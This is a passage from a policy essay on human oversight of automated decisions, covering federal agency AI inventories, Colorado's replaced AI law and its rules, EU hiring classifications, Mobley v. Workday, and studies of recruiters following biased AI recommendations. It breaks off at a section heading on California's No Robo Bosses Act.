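The test also conflicts with the aim of saving time. An official who spends ten minutes on each of 400 applications needs about 67 hours. AI that points her to the right page could shorten this considerably without replacing her judgement, which is the use Starr has in mind. But much of the saving would come from not reading the rest, and an official who reads only the highlighted lines won't notice relevant experience that the software missed. The more time an agency reports saving, the more closely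 an auditor should check whether its officials still review the whole record.

Someone reading the résumés could have caught a mistake that an AI tool reportedly made at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, citing NBC News, describes a tool that wrongly identified recruits as experienced law enforcement officers in autumn 2025. Many of them went to field offices without proper training. Futurism reports that the tool approved any résumé containing the word "officer", including those of people who only hoped to become ICE officers. The reports rely on unnamed officials, and it is unclear what review ICE required.

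### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

Agencies must publish annual inventories of their AI uses. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, puts the 2025 total at about 3,600, of which 12% were high-impact. The year before, roughly 16% were rights- or safety-impacting. The share fell partly because NASA added about 400 mostly research uses to its inventory, but the number of uses in these categories rose from roughly 340 to the 445 that GovExec (2026) reports.

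Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four that they accepted as high-impact. Many said this was because the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that this can be "really hard to tell" and that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. But that test would also cover trivial contributions unless OMB exempted them.

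The Department of Health and Human Services listed only two high-impact uses out of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* A low number does not prove misclassification, but inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have found classification problems at other agencies. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs did not classify its chatbots as high-impact even though clinicians used them for patient documentation. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general concluded that it needs better classifications, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

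FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results at the 3 April 2026 deadline. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which have large law enforcement operations, had not published updates.

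Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These may have been sensible corrections, since a general office assistant does not necessarily make decisions about people. But agencies rarely used waivers, as one would expect if reclassifying a system is easier than obtaining a waiver.

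DHS published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. ICE moved a licence plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE also retired two high-impact systems, a résumé screening tool and a score that estimated whether noncitizens would abscond. The inventory dates the résumé tool to January 2026, so it may not be the one that misidentified recruits the previous autumn.

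M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each determination, as far as the law allows. But the inventory fields in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) include a multiple-choice question about whether a use is high-impact and no space to explain the answer. Only deployed high-impact uses need entries on testing, training and appeals. When an agency downgrades a use, the public can therefore lose the information needed to judge that decision.

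The inventories also depend on agencies reporting their own uses. GAO, Congress's audit office, identified several AI tools that the tax authority had under contract to help build criminal cases but had left out of its inventory. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that officials had put AI adoption ahead of governance and cybersecurity controls (USDA OIG, 2026). The department also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

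Independent review requires staff as well as rules. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the same department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because of cuts. An agency in that position cannot credibly exempt a résumé screening tool by claiming that its officials read every application.

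## Colorado's two attempts at a list

The federal memorandum binds only federal agencies, so most rules for American private employers, schools and local police have to come from the states. In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program marking down older applicants. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account of the negotiations, says many in the technology industry feared the act would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado. Braidwood (2026), who heads a company that sells AI compliance services,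 reports that a 2025 bill moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

Colorado replaced the act before June. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

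### What the replacement dropped

The new act, SB 26-189, leaves out mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These would have made companies look for problems before anyone complained. The act relies much more on individuals, who get information and a chance to object after a decision has gone against them.

This change matters most for bias, which often shows only across many cases. A woman rejected by a biased program can ask for a human review, but the reviewer may find a plausible reason to reject her and never learn that the program rejected other women too. An employer required to study the program's results as a whole would have had a better chance of noticing the bias.

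Discrimination is still illegal, and the new act makes some lawsuits easier to resolve. A court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The act also voids most contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But a claimant still has to find the evidence. No one can say how well the 2024 duties would have worked, because no company ever had to follow them.

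Individuals keep three main protections under SB 26-189:

- Notice. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology before it does so, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, it must also explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language.
- Correction. People can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".
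- Meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

The limit on correction makes the review more important. An applicant can have the record corrected if a program has wrongly recorded that she has no degree, but her only recourse against a leadership score of 42 out of 100 is the review.

### Seven domains and their exemptions

Under the replacement, a consequential decision must concern one of seven domains. The 2024 act also included an eighth, legal services. For several domains, the Colorado General Assembly added exemptions or let organisations rely on their existing procedures.

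| Domain | Special treatment |
|---|---|
| Education enrolment or opportunity | Schools under the federal student records law can use their existing procedures |
| Employment | None |
| Buying or renting a home in Colorado | None |
| Financial or lending services | Notices under federal credit law can also satisfy the state's notice rules |
| Insurance | Insurers under a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant |
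| Health care | Most duties do not apply to organisations under the federal health privacy law |
| Essential government services and public benefits | None |

The act is unusually strict about employment. Its exemptions for insurers and health care organisations do not cover employment decisions. A hospital that is exempt from most of the act when it uses software to help choose treatments must still comply when it uses software to choose nurses. The act also has no minimum size and, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, applies to small organisations and nonprofits.

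It also covers more software than the EU's AI Act. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that the definition extends beyond AI to many programs employers have used for years. A program that uses a fixed rule to discard every application without a driving licence probably falls outside the EU Act but can fall within Colorado's, because it processes personal data to classify applicants.

The employment domain covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so Littler reads the act as excluding independent contractors. On that reading, a delivery company could use software to drop a self-employed courier without offering a review. Littler also reads the act as excluding applicants and employees who live outside Colorado. That is harder to reconcile with the text, which includes anyone whom a business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity "in Colorado", so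 someone in Utah who applies for a job in Denver seems to qualify.

Software that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer is exempt if it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A program that copies an applicant's past jobs into a table would be exempt, but if it adds "limited management experience", that phrase is arguably an inference. The federal hiring guidance raises the same difficulty.

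General chatbots are also exempt if their terms of use forbid their use for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions. The exemption probably doesn't help an employer who ranks CVs with a chatbot in breach of its terms, because the condition refers to the intention of "a person", which on a natural reading includes the employer.

### Schools, police and courts

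Education is on the list, but its protection is weaker than employment's. Schools and universities subject to FERPA, the federal student records law, can use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending records, together with any complaint or appeal process, instead of setting up a separate review, as long as families have a reasonable way to request corrections and, where applicable, reconsideration. This avoids duplication, but an office that normally corrects clerical errors may be poorly prepared to reconsider an admissions score.

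Ordinary marking may fall outside the act. In education, the act covers only decisions about access to, eligibility for, selection for or provision of an educational opportunity. A program that scores an entrance exam clearly affects who gets a place. It is less clear that a program that marks weekly essays does, even if enough low marks eventually lead to a pupil losing a scholarship.

Policing and criminal courts do not appear on the list. Essential government services do, but the act covers only decisions about providing a service or someone's access to it, and an arrest is neither in any ordinary sense. A police department that uses software to score applicants for patrol jobs might therefore have to offer them a human review, but the act would not require it to offer one to a man whom facial recognition software picked out as a suspect.

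Even the duty to the applicants is uncertain, because the act binds "a person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes public agencies. Legislators seem to have expected some agencies to comply, since the act covers government services and benefits, and its special rule for schools mentions a "district complaint or appeal process". The act probably omits criminal justice because it is part of Colorado's consumer protection law, rather than because legislators judged that mistakes there do less harm.

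### When does a score influence a decision?

Even in a listed domain, a person has these rights only if the software materially influenced the decision. An output that is only a minimal ("de minimis") factor does not meet that test. Businesses and regulators spent much of 2026 arguing over how much influence counts as material.

In August, Attorney General Phil Weiser's office proposed two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, the factor has to be trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not qualify merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, it only has to be less than substantial, and an output may qualify if independent factors played a much larger role. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, preferred Standard 2, arguing that under Standard 1 nearly every model output in a credit decision would count as material, even where independent factors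 drove the result.

Suppose an employer bases 10% of a hiring decision on a software score and 90% on an interview and a work sample. The score almost certainly counts under Standard 1 but may not under Standard 2, even though it could decide between two applicants who did equally well on everything else. Standard 2 also seems a poor fit for the statute, because "de minimis" normally means trivial, and many factors are neither trivial nor substantial.

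*Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a submission from the technology trade association CCIA, objected that Colorado's threshold was already far lower than California's. California's privacy rules apply only if a business makes a decision without human involvement.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the most important parts. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer is the whole employer, so hiding the scores from the hiring manager would not avoid the presumption if a recruiter had already used them to draw up the shortlist.

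An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision was made. The person responsible should have independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, with enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Decisions that departed from the output also count as evidence.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

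The August draft was easier on employers in one respect. Its presumption also required the output to match the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. In the version Staney quotes, a mismatch is only evidence for the employer. This seems an improvement, because a score can influence a decision that departs from it. For example, a manager might reject someone the software ranked second out of fifty because the ranking led her to expect more from the interview.

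If the employer's rebuttal succeeds, the act's duties no longer apply to that decision, and the applicant loses the right to a second review. Colorado's rule resembles the federal hiring guidance, which also exempts employers whose officials really assess the evidence themselves. But Colorado starts from the opposite assumption, so an employer there has to show that its review was independent, whereas a federal agency can classify its own use as not high-impact without explaining this publicly in any detail.

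As under the federal test, the evidence is indirect, because records of a manager's time and authority cannot show how she would have judged a candidate without seeing the score. Occasionally overruling the software is also weak evidence, since a manager may do so only in the easy cases. The employer would have a much stronger case if the manager wrote down her own assessment before seeing the score, but the presumption would still apply if she saw the score before making the final decision.

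Employers have a practical reason not to rely on rebutting the presumption, because they must give notice before they use the software and can't know in advance whether each manager will review each candidate properly. A cautious employer will post the notice and keep records in case it later needs a rebuttal. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for twenty years, doubts that many teams could produce such records today, because teams have tracked how fast recruiters work but not how recruiters decide.

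### What a human review must involve

The statute requires a trained reviewer who can change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. Under the adopted rules, an employer must confirm a request for review within ten days and finish the review within forty-five, and AI "may not assist" with the review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a similar ban in the August draft that covered all automated decision-making technology.

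The ban prevents an employer from answering a complaint about one program by running another, but it also makes each review slower. If sixty rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes half an hour, the employer needs thirty hours of trained staff time for a single vacancy. The adopted rules set out when a company may decline a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Those conditions matter because a large employer that rejects thousands of people by software has the strongest cost argument against reviews and the most people who might need one.

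Even a successful review may come too late for an applicant to get the job. If an employer rejects her on 4 January 2027, the explanation can arrive as late as 3 February. If she requests a review that day, the employer has until 20 March to finish it, and the statute doesn't require it to keep the job open in the meantime. The review is more useful to an employee who wants a pay decision reversed, or to someone who may apply to the same company again.

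### Objections from business and consumer groups

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) set out objections to the October draft from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. He asked the attorney general to narrow the presumption of material influence to the statutory standard. He complained that the department had not estimated compliance costs and that companies would receive the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them.

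Weiser's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise did not bind the office and that nobody had defined such violations. He asked for a grace period, staged deadlines, or at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the timetable and about conflicts with existing laws.

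The complaint about time is reasonable. The attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before 1 January, and an employer can hardly design a review procedure before knowing what the review must include. A twelve-month delay for every duty would be harder to justify, since posting a notice takes little preparation, so staged deadlines would work better. Crenshaw gave human review as his example of a duty that should start first, though it is among the hardest to prepare for.

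Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. There is a good case for putting the detail in binding rules, because applicants cannot sue under the act and depend on the attorney general to enforce it. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act in the first year and assumed the work would require less than half of one full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department will probably have to rely on complaints and companies' own records.

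From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has filed and how many chances to correct violations he has offered. These reports may show whether anyone is enforcing the act. But the reporting requirement expires in January 2030, along with the sixty-day period for correcting violations.

### The xAI suit and federal pressure

The April court order came after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act and the US Justice Department filed a complaint, according to KPA, a workplace compliance company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while the new legislation was pending.

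The Justice Department's involvement fitted a wider federal campaign. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of what was wrong with them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do that. But Colorado's legislature removed the duty the order had criticised within five months of its signing, and less than three weeks after the Justice Department's side won the temporary block. Local businesses had pressed for changes since well before the order, so federal pressure is at most part of the explanation.

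The dispute continued after Colorado replaced the act. KPA expected the new law to leave xAI's suit with little immediate practical effect, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could still delay the new law. In early December, Staney reported that a court order in the case had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. He also said the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

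The start date is still 1 January 2027. If the judge has not ruled by then, employers will have to give notices and offer reviews under a law that nobody can yet enforce. Once the hold ends, an employer with a fixable violation will normally get another sixty days to correct it.

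## Hiring: automated screening and the recruiters who check it

The EU, federal and Colorado lists all include hiring. According to Recital 57 of its preamble, the EU's AI Act does so because hiring software can affect people's careers and livelihoods and "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", for example against women, disabled people and certain age groups.

The European Commission adds in its draft guidelines that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers have more power and information than applicants. An employer knows what the job requires, who else applied and how the software scored them, while an applicant usually gets only a short rejection email. She can't tell from it whether the employer found someone better or the software misread her CV, so a right to complain helps her less than it would help someone who can see what went wrong.

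### Ranking, advertising and job descriptions

Under the draft guidelines, CV-ranking software counts as high-risk if it appreciably influences the hiring process, even if it does not determine who gets the job. It could do this by putting some applicants at the top of a list, for example.

The filter is available for software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database, and for software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. The distinction is sensible, but clerical software can also keep someone from getting a job. If it fails to recognise a foreign degree, the applicant won't appear in any search for graduates.

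Targeted job advertisements are on the list because people rarely apply for jobs they never hear about. Software that profiles people to decide who sees an advertisement is always high-risk, but placing a nursing vacancy on a nursing website is not, because anyone who visits the site can see it. Targeting is especially hard to oversee case by case because it leaves no rejected application for a recruiter to review. Someone would have to examine the whole audience to notice that a warehouse advertisement reached mostly men.

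For job descriptions, the classification depends on whether the recruiter or the program sets the requirements. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into readable prose performs a narrow procedural task. The program is high-risk if it generates the qualifications itself, because these help determine who can succeed. A program trained on past hires might list ten years of unbroken experience as a requirement, which would exclude many parents. The same chatbot can do either job, depending on what the recruiter types, so an employer may move into high-risk use without noticing.

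The EU entry also covers the selection of self-employed people, such as a platform's ranking of tradespeople, while Littler reads the Colorado statute as excluding independent contractors.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software concerns who is responsible when a program screens out applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, submitted more than 100 applications to companies that use software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems. All were rejected, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

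Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed another legal basis for holding it responsible. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruits candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

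In the same July 2024 ruling, the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intends it to.

If the agent theory succeeds at trial, software companies will have a strong reason to test how their programs treat different groups of applicants across all their customers. A single employer can't do this because it sees only its own applicants. The AI Act is meant to have a similar effect in advance, by giving duties to providers as well as deployers.

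In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must actively join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low, because Mobley only had to allege a unified policy affecting all the applicants. The use of Workday's recommendation system was enough. According to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026), people aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

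### The 2026 rulings and Workday's reply

Workday argued in January that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the order unremarkable because courts have let applicants bring such claims for years. Lin dismissed the California claims of plaintiffs who lived elsewhere, but allowed them to add facts connecting their cases to the state. She also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect these conditions.

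The plaintiffs' amended complaint alleged that the scoring and rejections originated from Workday's California headquarters. In June, the court let most of the complaint proceed, including the California claims (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The most important part of the ruling, described in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. The disability claim also returned, and the plaintiffs now alleged that software could infer illness from signs such as employment gaps. Workday had disputed only whether they were allowed to add this allegation, so the court did not decide whether it was strong enough.

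On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs challenge three features that compare CVs with job postings, measure how well applications match a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built these features, the features were trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

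If that is right, the case for a single trial is weaker, because applicants to different companies may have faced very different software. Oversight would also be harder, since testing the software at one employer would reveal little about the software at another. The hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to sue individually, and few people would do that over a job they might not have got anyway.

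### Did anyone read the applications?

*Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports Mobley's allegation that the software blocked him before employers could consider him. According to ASE, he also says that some rejections arrived at one or two in the morning. The timing suggests automation but doesn't prove it. A recruiter may have decided the previous afternoon and had the system send the email overnight, or the employer may have set a simple rule that rejected anyone without a certain licence.

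No court has found that Workday's software rejected Mobley, that nobody read his applications, or that the software disadvantages older people. So far, courts have decided which claims may proceed, mostly by assuming that the allegations are true. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age collective.

The case shows how little an applicant can find out. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties still dispute whether the software scored these applicants. Both the AI Act and the Colorado statute will require notice that an employer uses such software. That notice would settle part of the question at the start, but it would not establish whether a person had looked at the application.

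In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) concludes from the survey that having a recruiter check the software is now the most common arrangement. But the survey records only what companies said they do, and a review can take five seconds. Whether human review protects applicants depends on what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

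### What people do with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

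Participants did the first round without AI. In three further rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate level approximated the bias the researchers had measured in real language models, and some participants saw the same bias in reverse. The usable data cover 1,526 rounds. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager:

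| Recommendations shown | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups almost equally when they chose without the software, but reproduced its bias nearly exactly when they saw its recommendations. Their choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then the difference was small. In some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

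The experiment probably overstates how readily people would follow the software's recommendations in a real office. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The software also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught a bad recommendation. But bias often affects choices between similar candidates, where a recruiter has no particular reason to object to any one recommendation.

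*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had taken a test earlier. In the hiring version, the test was adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had done well.

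About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more sceptical, and they were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair program they no longer did, and with the generic program they discriminated against women. The fair program did not remove bias by nationality.

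Unlike Wilson's participants, these professionals mostly did not defer to the software. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more money by following it consistently. They may have differed from Wilson's participants because they compared visibly different applicants and had stated their own preferences beforehand. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

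The two results differ less for applicants than they seem to. Even weak influence reversed the direction of gender bias, and frequent overriding did not help, because participants overrode the fair program as readily as the biased one, partly to suit their own preferences. An employer therefore can't show that its oversight works by counting how often recruiters disagree with the software. The Commission's research blog, EU Policy Lab (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

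### How recruiters describe their own work

Experiments last less than an hour, but recruiters use these tools every day. In *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), 22 American recruiters described how they use generative AI. Most felt fully in control, and several insisted that AI made no real decisions. Yet one said she did not need to double-check the applicants her screening tool filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she gave the agent its instructions.

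AI also shaped decisions before anyone chose a candidate. Recruiters used it to define what a job required, write interview questions, draw up scoring guides and summarise the answers. One recruiter pasted AI summaries into candidates' files for the hiring manager and said it was very uncommon for anyone to check the full transcript. The federal hiring memorandum allows AI summaries only if an official also reviews the underlying record.

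Some recruiters were losing the skills that oversight depends on, and Surati and colleagues found the problem most severe among junior staff. Many also felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers had set targets for it and applicants were using it to send more applications, all of them polished. Several recruiters had come to distrust CVs that matched the job too well and relied on instinct instead, which may bring back the prejudices they hoped software would remove.

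The interviews covered a small group of volunteers, all of whom used generative AI, and did not measure how many mistakes anyone missed. Still, their accounts suggest that a recruiter's confidence that she is in control is poor evidence that she is.

### Human recruiters also discriminate

If recruiters are biased too, as good evidence suggests, requiring them to check software could make hiring less fair. In a 2004 American field experiment, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise similar ones with Black-sounding names. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a 2022 field study in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

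Other software has done much worse. When University of Washington researchers had three language models rank résumés, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. Newer models may differ in either direction. Results vary too much between systems to show that software is generally fairer or less fair than people.

The most useful recent comparison is *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023 they have also seen a list of AI recommendations, which they may ignore. The paper divides the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. At a ratio of 0.8, if recruiters contact ten in every thousand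 men, they contact eight in every thousand women.

The AI's top recommendations alone would have produced a ratio of about 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the AI's list and searched for themselves achieved 0.81, and those who looked at the list and then searched achieved 0.85. The combination was the fairest because of the recruiters' own searches, not their checking of the list. The ratio was 0.88 among the people they found by searching and only 0.79 among those they picked from the list.

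Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database rather than women and men with equal qualifications. Kaya works for Jobindex. But the pattern fits a simple explanation: a recruiter who can only accept or reject names on a list cannot select anyone the software left off.

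Human bias is therefore a reason to test the recruiter and the software together, rather than to remove the recruiter. There is still reason to require oversight in hiring, because software can spread one flaw much further than a prejudiced recruiter can. An applicant whom one recruiter treats unfairly can try another company, but if many companies use the same program with similar settings, she may meet the same mistake at each of them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, though identical mistakes are less likely if Workday is right that the software is configured separately for each customer.

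### Measures that may help reviewers

Few measures have good evidence behind them. Some of Wilson's participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening résumés. They chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Taking the test first may therefore help, but this has not been proven.

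The Jobindex results support giving recruiters time and access to the whole candidate pool. Women fared better among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those whose details they only glanced at, which suggests that closer attention helps. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, but the study did not test the effect of this.

The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Recruiters rarely get such feedback because they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers also check overrides for bias and monitor final outcomes. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan call for additional impact assessments. Colorado had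 enacted a requirement for impact assessments and then dropped it.

Neither experiment tested whether recruiters choose more fairly if they record their own assessment of each applicant before they see the software's. This extra step would reduce the time savings for which employers buy the software.

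## Discipline and dismissal: California's No Robo Bosses Act

Employers also use software to decide who keeps a job. In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that hears workers' complaints, after a warehouse worker challenged his dismissal. The letter, quoted in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), described a system that tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. CBS News reports that in about a year Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore site, roughly 10% of the workforce, for inefficiency.

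Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes a system that issued warnings for missed targets and unexplained absences from a workstation. Managers asked workers about absences each day and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them, but after several warnings the system fired the worker automatically.

The letter and the reply are compatible, because a dismissal can be automatic by default and still be open to override. They also had different purposes. Describing the process as automatic helps an employer answer a claim of unfair dismissal, because it suggests that no manager acted on a grudge. Emphasising the role of supervisors helps when the press accuses an employer of letting software fire people. The override protected workers only to the extent that supervisors used it.

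### Why dismissal may need a stronger rule than hiring

The loss of an income that already pays the rent does not by itself justify a stricter rule for dismissal than for hiring. A rejected applicant loses only a chance of a job, but someone who has been out of work for a year may need that job as badly as a dismissed worker needs hers.

The better reason is that the employer has more evidence. A recruiter may know nothing about an applicant beyond a CV and a score. An employer considering dismissal usually has months of the employee's work, her supervisor's opinion and a personnel file, and can ask her what happened. A human reviewer can therefore check the score against other evidence.

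Dismissals are also much rarer than rejections. At Baltimore's rate of 300 dismissals in about thirteen months, reviewing each one for half an hour would have taken less than twelve hours a month.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

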